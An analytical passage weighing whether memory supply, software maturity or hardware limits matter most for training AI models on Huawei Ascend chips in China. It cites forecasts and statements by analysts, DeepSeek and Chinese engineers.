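Observers disagree about which problem most limits training on Chinese chips. The argument that supply is the main limit comes mostly from SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued that Huawei could get enough processor dies but not enough high-bandwidth memory. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce enough memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They also thought that DeepSeek would already have released R2 and V4 if there were no export controls.

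That forecast looks too low. IDC's 28% share implies that Huawei sold about 560,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026 alone. Some of those may have contained stockpiled memory, and Patel and colleagues had assumed no smuggling. Supply was still tight. In April, according to 财联社, DeepSeek said that a lack of high-end computing limited how many requests it could handle with V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes became widely available.

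财联社 puts more weight on software, arguing that the cost of moving training to new tools will decide how large the market for domestic chips can become. Shan and Patel disagree, describing Huawei's software as "already mature and well developed". But much of their evidence concerns individual operators and running V4.1-Flash, so it does not settle how easily a lab could complete a long training run. Huawei also points to its work on vLLM, a popular inference program. It contributed a plug-in system that its engineer Hu Ting compared to "a universal socket" for different chips. That system helps with inference but not with the backward pass or the optimizer, which training needs.

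Others emphasize the hardware. Feng reported that the Shenzhen government compared inference to a one-way road and post-training to a road with flyovers and loops, which multiply the demand for computing and communication. China Telecom's engineers named the 910C's vector units and memory bandwidth as its weak points. But Chen Lin, who runs Huawei Cloud's China business, said Ascend advances by one generation a year and doubles its computing performance each time, according to TrendForce. The published peak speeds do not support this for the latest generation, since a 950DT in FP8 is at most about a quarter faster than a 910C at 16 bits. Chen may have meant whole supernodes or a different measure.

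The main barrier seems to differ between labs. Meituan and China Telecom trained large models on chips with these weaknesses, so the hardware alone does not prevent it. DeepSeek's failure in 2025 looks more like a problem of software and time than of hardware. For a lab that has already adapted its software, the main barrier is probably supply, because few Chinese labs can divert as many cards as Meituan used from serving their users.
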